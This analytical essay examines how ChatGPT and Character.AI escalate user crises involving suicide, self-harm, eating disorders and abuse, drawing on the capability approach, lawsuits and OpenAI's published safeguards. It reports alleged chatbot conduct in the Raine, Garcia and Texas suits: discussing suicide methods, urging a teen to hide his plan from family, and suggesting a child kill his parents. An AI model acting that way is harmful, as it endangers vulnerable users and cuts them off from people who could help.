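# Which threats to their users chatbots escalate: suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and abuse, 2023–2025

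## Threatened functionings and the levels at which a chatbot can respond

Companies that run chatbots have rules for responding when a conversation suggests that a user is in danger. The chatbot may refuse a request or offer a hotline number. The company may have an employee read the conversation, or may tell a parent or the police. The response depends largely on the kind of danger. Under the rules OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025, a teenager's messages about suicide could set off an alert to a parent, but messages only about having lost every friend could not.

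The alert worked only where parent and teenager had linked their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes software that looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and OpenAI contacts the parent if there are signs of acute distress, unless the parent has opted out. Self-harm is the only trigger OpenAI lists, though it does not explicitly exclude loneliness. For other parts of a teenager's life, OpenAI offered milder measures that did not include telling anyone. Linked accounts showed less content about extreme beauty ideals, and parents could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable.

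Comparing such rules across companies requires one set of terms for what a danger threatens and another for how strong a response is. The first comes from the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. Both were writing about how to judge societies, not chatbots.

### Functioning and capability

In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) objected to measuring a country's development by its national product, because income is only a means. Two people with different metabolic rates can eat the same food and end up differently nourished. Sen focused instead on what people manage to do and be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and moving about as they wish. He called these doings and beings functionings. Being alive, having friends and being educated are also functionings.

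A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Sen represents a life as a list with one entry for each functioning, such as how well nourished the person is, how much schooling she has and whether she has friends. Her capability is the set of all the lists she could have chosen, including the one she lives. Sen suggests that her well-being may depend on both the life she leads and the set she chose it from, so two people with identical lives could differ in well-being if only one of them had other lives open to her.

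In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) uses an example from Sen to explain the difference between functioning and capability. A person who is starving and a person who is fasting have the same nutritional functioning, but only the person fasting could eat. An eating disorder doesn't fit easily into either case, because the person may have food available, as someone fasting does, yet be little freer to eat than someone who has none.

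A formal right does not amount to a capability unless the person has a real opportunity to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Similarly, a hotline number is a means of getting help in a crisis, but whether a frightened fifteen-year-old can use it depends on things the chatbot cannot supply, such as a room where nobody overhears the call.

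Nussbaum thinks governments should promote capabilities and leave adults free to use them or not. She sees a moral difference between promoting health and promoting the opportunity to be healthy. She makes an exception for children, who can defensibly be required to function in certain ways, as in compulsory schooling, because their capabilities as adults depend on it. OpenAI's alerts follow a similar division, although the company doesn't appeal to any such theory. Once a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent receives alerts by default. For an adult, alerts go to someone else only if the adult has chosen that person in advance, using the feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced.

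### Nussbaum's list and the survival line

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and argues that a decent political order must secure at least a threshold level of each for every citizen. The right-hand column below, which is not from Nussbaum, divides the matching functionings into survival-level ones (staying alive, keeping bodily health and being free from assault) and broader ones that make up the rest of a good life.

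| Central capability | What it covers, in brief | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a life of normal length | Survival-level |
| Bodily health | Good health, adequate food, shelter | Survival-level |
| Bodily integrity | Security against assault, including sexual assault and domestic violence; free movement; sexual and reproductive choice | Survival-level, as regards assault |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, expression, pleasurable experience | Broader |
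| Emotions | Attachment to others; emotional growth that fear and anxiety do not stunt | Broader |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life | Broader |
| Affiliation | Social life with others; self-respect and freedom from humiliation | Broader |
| Other species | Living in relation to animals, plants and nature | Broader |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | Broader |
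| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property, work | Broader |

The labels apply to functionings because a company can, at best, learn something about how a user is doing from a conversation. It learns much less about what other options she had.

Nussbaum would object to reading the table as a ranking, because she argues that a nation cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by supplying a great deal of another. The two capabilities that she thinks organise all the others, affiliation and practical reason, are both on the broader side of the line. She compares people who are well fed but have no say in planning their own health and nutrition to infants in someone else's care.

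Sen's notion of "basic capabilities" comes closer to the survival line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these as the freedom to do some basic things necessary for survival and for escaping poverty or other serious deprivation, which covers more than survival. Sen meant the notion only for setting the cut-off below which a person counts as deprived, and he did not think it much use for ranking living standards. It is a loose precedent for the survival line, but it does not include an argument that survival should take priority. Nussbaum's theory concerns what governments owe to citizens and puts no duty on a software company. In comparing chatbots, it serves as a list of what a person stands to lose.

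### Six levels of response

Responses range from a sentence the model declines to write to a report to the police. Six levels cover them.

1. The chatbot refuses to assist. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models not to provide instructions for self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).
2. The chatbot gives support and refers the user to a service. When someone in the United States expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT points to 988, the national suicide and crisis line.
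3. The company changes or withdraws the service. Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI personas, decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18, as Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported.
4. The company sends the chat to a human reviewer. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm other people, a small team trained on its usage policies reads the conversation.
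5. The company tells a parent or chosen contact. An adult's Trusted Contact on ChatGPT may receive a brief message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript attached.
6. The company tells emergency services or police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

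Escalation means levels 4 to 6, where the company brings in someone from outside the conversation. This includes an employee who reads a flagged chat, even if she then closes the case and tells nobody. The levels are ordered roughly by how far a response reaches beyond the conversation, not by how much it affects the user. A teenager attached to a Character.AI persona may well be more upset by losing it than by a review she never hears about.

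A single incident can pass through several levels. With Trusted Contact, automated monitoring first flags a conversation that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact directly. Reviewers look at the case next, and OpenAI notifies the contact only if they share the concern.

Public discussion of chatbot "safeguards" easily confuses rules about what the model may say, referrals and escalation. OpenAI's post of August 2025 encourages this by presenting all three as layers of one stack. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to hurt herself. A rule about what the model may say can require it to withhold the instructions without requiring it to offer anything else. A referral adds a hotline number, but she has to make the call, and if she doesn't, nobody else will know. With escalation,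 whether someone else finds out is no longer entirely her choice. A company that announces "protections for self-harm" may therefore mean measures that involve only the user and the chatbot, or measures that can lead to someone else being alerted, for example by a text message to her mother.

Each level can also fail while the others work. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. Escalation depends on classifiers (models that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "possible suicidal intent") and on reviewers, and either can miss a danger or flag one that isn't there. OpenAI accepts some false alarms about teenagers so that it can alert parents to real dangers.

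### Danger to the user and danger to others

At level 6, OpenAI's response depended on who was at risk. In August 2025 the company said that its reviewers might refer a case to law enforcement if a user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. It was not referring self-harm cases, citing users' privacy. A month later it was still working out when it might contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

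The asymmetry was still visible in April 2026. OpenAI commits to notifying the police of credible and imminent threats to others. For users at risk of self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging them to talk to professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help. That last step is a level 2 response rather than level 6, because the user has to make the call. OpenAI also bans people who use ChatGPT to plan violence, which is a level 3 response. It does so to protect their potential victims, so these bans are not evidence of how it treats users who are themselves in danger.

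Rules about dangerous users therefore serve only as a comparison. Abuse is a harder case because the danger to the user comes from a third person, who may never have used the chatbot. A user who reports violence at home is not planning to harm anyone or thinking of harming herself, so a rule written for either situation may not cover her.

### Where suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and abuse fall

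Suicide threatens life, and self-harm threatens bodily health, as well as life when the injury is severe. Self-harm does not fall under bodily integrity as Nussbaum describes it, because that category concerns security against assault by others. Eating disorders fall under bodily health, where she lists adequate nourishment, and severe ones also threaten life. Abuse has the most explicit place of the four, because she names both sexual assault and domestic violence under bodily integrity. Non-physical abuse through humiliation or fear is harder to place, but it mainly threatens affiliation and emotions.

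With that qualification, all four threaten survival-level functionings, so the survival line alone cannot explain why a company would treat them differently. If suicide leads to an alert and an eating disorder leads only to a refusal, the reason may be how quickly the danger develops or how easily software can detect it. The survival line does distinguish these four from losses such as the friendless teenager's.

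All four threats also damage the broader functionings. Nussbaum uses the term "corrosive disadvantage", which she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for a deprivation with particularly large effects in other areas of life. Her example is domestic violence, which in the case she discusses harmed a woman's health, emotional well-being, relationships and ability to plan. The broader functionings also affect the threats. OpenAI justifies Trusted Contact by saying that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. The company's strongest response for adults at risk of self-harm thus uses friendship as a means of keeping someone alive, but the loss of friendship is not itself a reason to alert anyone.

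### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- Early 2023: OpenAI begins training its models to withhold self-harm instructions.
- March 2025: Character.AI introduces parental controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
- 26 August 2025: OpenAI publishes an account of how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT, including alerts to parents.
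- 25 November 2025: Character.AI's users under 18 lose open-ended chat, the date that Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives.
- 7 May 2026: OpenAI begins rolling out Trusted Contact for adults.

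## ChatGPT: suicide and self-harm, from hotline referral to alerts

Until September 2025, OpenAI's published policy was to respond to users who wrote about suicide only within the conversation. In early 2023, it began training ChatGPT on tone as well as refusals. If a user wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, ChatGPT was supposed to acknowledge her feelings and steer her towards help. It referred Americans to the 988 helpline, people in Britain to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. OpenAI also used classifiers to block replies that broke its rules, with stricter blocking for minors and logged-out users.

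The lawsuit that put the most pressure on this approach concerns a boy whose parents say he kept talking to ChatGPT for months while OpenAI's own software detected that he was in danger.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, had died by suicide that April. According to the Raines' *Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety by late autumn, and told it in December that he found the option of suicide calming. The Raines allege that ChatGPT later discussed methods with him and helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, and they want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other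 vulnerable users.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and uploaded image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages. It gave 181 of these a confidence score above 50% and 23 a score above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. Yet the Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They argue that the company could have ended the chats, redirected him to help or flagged messages for human review. They also argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse, since it turns down requests for the full text of a copyrighted book.

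Of the 377 flags, 196 scored 50% or less, and a company that called a parent over every such message, taken alone, would alarm many families needlessly. But the account also had 23 high-confidence flags, and its weekly count rose roughly tenfold in four months, which would give a human reviewer ample reason to look.

Scoring messages and images one at a time can also miss risk that is clear from the whole conversation. The last image Adam uploaded, on the morning he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk despite the months of messages before it. The Raines say OpenAI had the technology to analyse whole conversations, and that doing so with Adam's would have revealed increasing isolation and explicit planning.

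They also allege that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it out of sight. If this account is accurate, ChatGPT discouraged him from involving his family, whom an alert would have reached.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back to several years before he used it. OpenAI also wrote in the filing that Adam had told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life", according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). According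 to The Decoder, OpenAI thought the family had quoted the chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check either side's reading against them.

The 377 flags and the 100 referrals can both be accurate. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, which they call perfunctory. The two sides dispute how much a referral helps a user who has already received dozens and is still getting worse. OpenAI's point about the people Adam approached also applies to alerts, since an alert to a parent or friend helps only if that person understands it and can act.

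Many other families have since sued. OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits to the claims that states had recently settled with Meta. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, it was still unsettled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths, and the Raines' figures remain allegations.

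### The rule against ending the conversation

The Raines later amended their complaint to add a history of ChatGPT's rules that differs sharply from OpenAI's account. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT refused outright to answer questions about self-harm when it launched in 2022. On 8 May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The Raines think OpenAI did this to keep people talking. They say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

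The disputed phrase does appear in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) still wrote that in mental health discussions the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". The assistant should "help the user feel heard", explore what the user is experiencing and offer resources. In one example, an American user writes that she might kill herself. A good reply sympathises, suggests that she reach out to someone she trusts, and gives the 988 hotline number and a crisis text line. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations: a cheerful reminder that life has much to offer, an attempt to change the subject, and a statement, without sympathy, that the assistant is not a therapist, followed by the hotline number.

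OpenAI writes that "we aim to maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as is safe and feasible. It gives self-harm instructions as an example of a request where this aim conflicts with preventing harm and the model should not simply comply. ChatGPT is therefore meant to refuse the request but keep talking to the user.

The Raines call this a contradiction, because the model has to keep engaging with self-harm while avoiding reinforcing it. That seems too strong, since crisis counsellors do both, and someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and is told "I can't answer that" may not bring them up again. But the rule is harder to defend given OpenAI's concession that the chatbot becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer. If it must never end the conversation, the user in most danger may get the least reliable replies, with nobody else in a position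 to notice.

The Model Spec can't close that gap, because it governs what the model writes and OpenAI handles monitoring elsewhere. But it does directly protect a user's social functioning. The assistant must not form any relationship with a user that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. If a user wants to stop speaking to all her friends, the assistant should encourage her to talk to them or to someone else she trusts, but nobody outside the chat is told.

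### The post of 26 August 2025

OpenAI published an account of its safeguards, the source for much of the history above, on the day the Raines filed their suit. The company said that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to publish sooner than planned.

OpenAI said the failures in long conversations occurred because parts of the model's safety training could degrade as the number of messages grew. It also acknowledged that replies it should have blocked had reached users, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. Both weaknesses resemble what the Raines describe. They say Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day towards the end.

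They also allege, drawing on OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5, that the company's tests missed the problem because they used single prompts. Testers asked GPT-4o one harmful question, recorded the answer, and moved on to the next. GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions under that method, but it can't detect a safeguard that fails after hundreds of messages.

OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". A week later, Axios observed that a human therapist would have had a duty to report in the case of a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. Her mother had described the case in the New York Times. ChatGPT did not encourage the suicide, but it did not alert anyone either.

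OpenAI was willing to pass on a conversation about attacking a neighbour, which is just as private as one about suicide, so privacy alone does not explain the policy. The two cases differ because the neighbour never agreed to the risk. A suicidal adult has a claim to decide who knows about her state of mind, and she may well stop writing about it if she expects the police to come. These are respectable reasons not to call the police, but much weaker reasons not to take milder steps, such as having a trained reviewer read the chat or contacting a person she has chosen in advance. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because the same post raised the idea of letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a designated person in severe cases.

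### Threats to other people

In August 2025, OpenAI's rule was that it might refer users to the police if they threatened others. By April 2026, the rule had become a firm commitment to do so, and that month OpenAI also described the process in some detail.

OpenAI uses automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, to search for signs of planned violence. Trained staff read what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it for closer review. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk against structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps its criteria for police referral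 flexible because someone planning violence may never state the target, means and timing in a chat.

Suicidal users can be just as indirect as users who threaten others, so reading ambiguous messages with the same care would help with self-harm too. OpenAI later built a similar process for self-harm, but it alerts a relative or friend rather than the police.

Some people endanger others and themselves at once. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over his death, arguing that it duplicated the state suit over hers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death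 by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide that way. OpenAI's rules also separate the two dangers. The company could have reported a credible threat against his mother to the police, whereas a threat only against himself called for referring him to a crisis line.

### Altman's statement and the alerts to parents

A week after the August post, OpenAI set out plans for the next 120 days. Axios reported that the company had begun routing some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models that it considered more consistent in applying safety rules. On the six-level scale, this routing is a mild form of level 3, because the company changes the service while the user keeps chatting.

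On 16 September, Altman (2025) explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* why teenagers would get different treatment. He described three principles that conflict. The first is that conversations with an AI deserve the kind of protection that the law gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer. The second is that adults should be free to use ChatGPT as they like within very broad limits, which the company internally calls "Treat our adult users like adults". The third is that, for teenagers, safety comes before privacy and freedom.

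Altman said that ChatGPT should by default withhold suicide instructions but should, for example, help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. It would not give a teenager that help. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. Altman promised no such contact for adults, though he listed "threats to someone's life" among the critical risks that might go to human reviewers. He didn't explain whether that included a threat to the user's own life.

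OpenAI introduced the alerts to parents on 29 September. The steps below combine its announcement with its current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

1. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian.
2. Once the accounts are linked, it may take a few hours before the system can send an alert.
3. Automated systems flag possible signs of self-harm, and trained reviewers decide whether the concern is serious.
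4. OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification, with a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, some support resources. The parent never sees the conversation.

A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, but safety alerts stop. They also stop when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. The largest gap is that parents who never linked accounts with their teenager get no alert, however alarming the teenager's messages are. Axios thought it could be hard to persuade teenagers to link their accounts. Adam Raine's parents could have received an alert under this system only if he and one of them had linked their accounts first.

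OpenAI has been less definite than Altman about contacting the emergency services. Its procedure for doing so was still unfinished on 29 September. Its help page now advises parents to call the emergency services if they believe a teenager faces an immediate threat, and lists no situation in which OpenAI would call them itself. The page also adds two alert triggers to the original one: signs of disordered eating, and the closing of a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

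### The figures of 27 October 2025

A month after the alerts began, OpenAI published estimates of how many people they might concern. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are counted in more than one group.

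The same post reported how well an updated version of GPT-5 replied to such users. OpenAI measured this in three ways. An automated grader scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's replies with those of older models, including GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. OpenAI also estimated how replies had changed in live traffic.

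| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Automated compliance score, updated GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, as clinicians judged them | 52% (630 replies) | 39% (677 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
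| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

Suicide and self-harm had the highest score before the update and so the least room to improve. The test sets differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But the pattern fits OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier work had prioritized acute self-harm.

"Compliant" here means that a reply fully matched OpenAI's own description of good behaviour, so an outside clinician might not approve of every compliant reply. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad replies, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users in ordinary use. When OpenAI had clinicians judge replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. Two people who each called half the replies desirable at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the clinicians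 agreed modestly more than chance would predict, but still often differed on what a good reply was.

OpenAI also tested the problem it had admitted to in August. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which it chose because they were likely to go wrong. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and the conversations may still be short compared with months of daily use.

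The count of users is uncertain too. OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who hint at suicide or think about it without a plan. It may also count some users wrongly, because OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The company compares the problem to screening for a rare disease.

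Escalation is hard partly because few users show explicit signs of suicidal planning: 1,500 in every million weekly users. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Among a million weekly users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about one flagged user in eight would show such signs.

Without a reviewer, seven of every eight alerts would therefore go out by mistake. With reviewers, the company has to pay people to read many private conversations, most of them from users who are in no such danger. A stricter threshold would reduce both problems, but it would also miss more people who are at risk. This helps explain why OpenAI reserves alerts for signs of acute distress rather than sending one whenever a teenager mentions suicide.

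The October scores measure only ChatGPT's replies, including refusals and referrals. They don't measure escalation, such as how often reviewers spotted a real emergency or how many parents received a message. A later section covers outside tests of the alerts. Emotional attachment was as common in these estimates as explicit suicidal planning, but it led only to better-worded replies, not to alerts.

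### The Under-18 Principles

In December 2025 OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments behind them. The model should put a teenager's safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and should promote support from people and resources offline. It should treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults, and be open about what they can expect. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

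The principles call for extra care with self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, and body image and disordered eating. They also cover requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. This relates to the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his plans from his family, although OpenAI does not mention the case.

Under the principles, when the risk is imminent, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line, which is still a referral. The principles govern the model's replies, and the alerts to parents are separate. A teenager without a linked parent therefore gets more careful replies and stronger encouragement to call someone, but she still decides whether to call.

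Both sets of protections require OpenAI to know which users are teenagers. It had so far relied on users stating their age at sign-up and on parents linking accounts. It was now beginning to introduce software that predicts a user's age, and planned to apply the teenage rules when the prediction was uncertain. Adults wrongly treated as teenagers would have to prove their age. The software extends the stricter content rules to people who never stated their age, but it doesn't extend the alerts, because OpenAI still wouldn't know who their parents are.

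### Trusted Contact and memory across conversations

Adults had no counterpart to the parental alert until 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If that person declines, the user can ask someone else. The user can remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

OpenAI says it tries to finish its human review of each case in under an hour. Adult users first get a warning in ChatGPT that their contact may receive a message, but OpenAI's descriptions of the parental alert mention no such warning for teenagers.

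Only self-harm triggers a message to the contact an adult user has named. OpenAI's help page describes the trigger more narrowly, as a serious safety concern involving suicide. If a user's chats reveal violence at home or a severe eating disorder, her contact therefore gets no alert on those grounds.

Making the feature voluntary addresses the privacy objection that OpenAI raised in August 2025, because nobody learns about an adult's state of mind unless she has arranged it. But it also limits coverage, since she has to foresee a crisis while she is well enough to change her settings, and she needs someone to name. People with no close connections are least able to use the feature, although OpenAI's case for it is based on the value of such connections. When adults haven't set it up, ChatGPT still responds to suicidal messages with support and a hotline.

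A week later, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can draw on them in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They address a weakness that the August 2025 post had identified, in which a user mentions suicide in one chat, then asks something in another that looks harmless on its own.

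OpenAI reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in its internal tests. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still gets such cases wrong. A rise from 20% to 30% would be a 50% improvement, but so would a rise from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That is a good score, but an occasional error about whether a user has been suicidal could affect ChatGPT's replies for as long as the summary is kept.

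The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber safety as possible extensions, and in both the danger is to other people. It does not mention eating disorders or abuse, even though both tend to emerge gradually over many conversations.

### Level of response by age group and date

The table covers cases where a user's messages suggest suicide or self-harm. The numbers refer to the six levels of response. Each row gives the responses OpenAI had announced by that date, though its systems did not always carry them out.

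| Date | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1–2: no self-harm instructions; support and encouragement to seek help | 1–2: the same |
| August 2025 | 1–2: no referral to police, on privacy grounds | 1–2: the same, with stricter blocking of replies |
| September 2025 | 1–3: some chats showing acute distress go to reasoning models. Altman leaves room for human review of threats to life (4) | 1–3 for all; 4–5 if a parent has linked accounts. Altman promises contact with the authorities (6) if harm is imminent and parents are out of reach, but the procedure is unfinished |
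| December 2025 | 1–3: unchanged | 1–3 for all, under the stricter Under-18 Principles; 4–5 with a linked parent |
| May 2026 | 1–3 for all; 4–5 if the user has a Trusted Contact | 1–3 for all; 4–5 with a linked parent |

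## Character.AI: crisis pop-ups, then no open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide ten months before OpenAI did. It added a hotline message, then a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters. OpenAI let teenagers keep using ChatGPT and built a way to alert their parents. Character.AI's published safety pages describe no alert to parents about a crisis.

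### Characters that users make

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. A user chooses a character's name, voice, description and greeting, and can then publish the character for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Many imitate celebrities, historical figures or fictional characters. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) lists entertainment, role-play and companionship as the main attractions.

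Users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Infobae counts about 12 million monthly users, while the Los Angeles Times gives more than 20 million. Of some 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million belong to people who gave an age under 18 at registration. The true number of minors may be higher, since teenagers can lie about their age.

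Role-play makes danger harder to recognise. When someone writes to ChatGPT that she wants to die, she is probably writing about herself. On Character.AI, the same words may be part of a story she is making up with a character, or she may mean them and the character may answer as if they were fiction. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that every chat carries a notice that the character isn't a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. The notice doesn't cover what users themselves write.

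### The Garcia and Texas lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Garcia alleges that he began using Character.AI shortly after turning 14 in April 2023 and that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He came to feel he was in love with a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

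Garcia alleges that this attachment made him withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents described in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), he was messaging a character in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it. Garcia also alleges that the company neither offered him help nor notified her. If her account is right, the harm began with his ties to his family, well before his death.

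Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, accusing it of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17, Nolan reported. They allege that a chatbot told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. If the allegations are true, his parents would have had reason to want an alert for their own safety as well as his.

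Character.AI has publicly responded to the families' suits by saying that it takes safety seriously. It moved to dismiss the Garcia case in January 2025, according to Garcia's (2025) testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company argued that the First Amendment bars such a suit, as it has long barred similar claims against other media, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE.

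Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims on 21 May 2025. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that Garcia could pursue wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims against the company, its founders and Google. Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet and the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to the Free Speech Center, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what had happened.

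For product liability, she treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples included the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms. Garcia's complaint that nobody alerted her also seems to concern a missing feature more than anything a character wrote.

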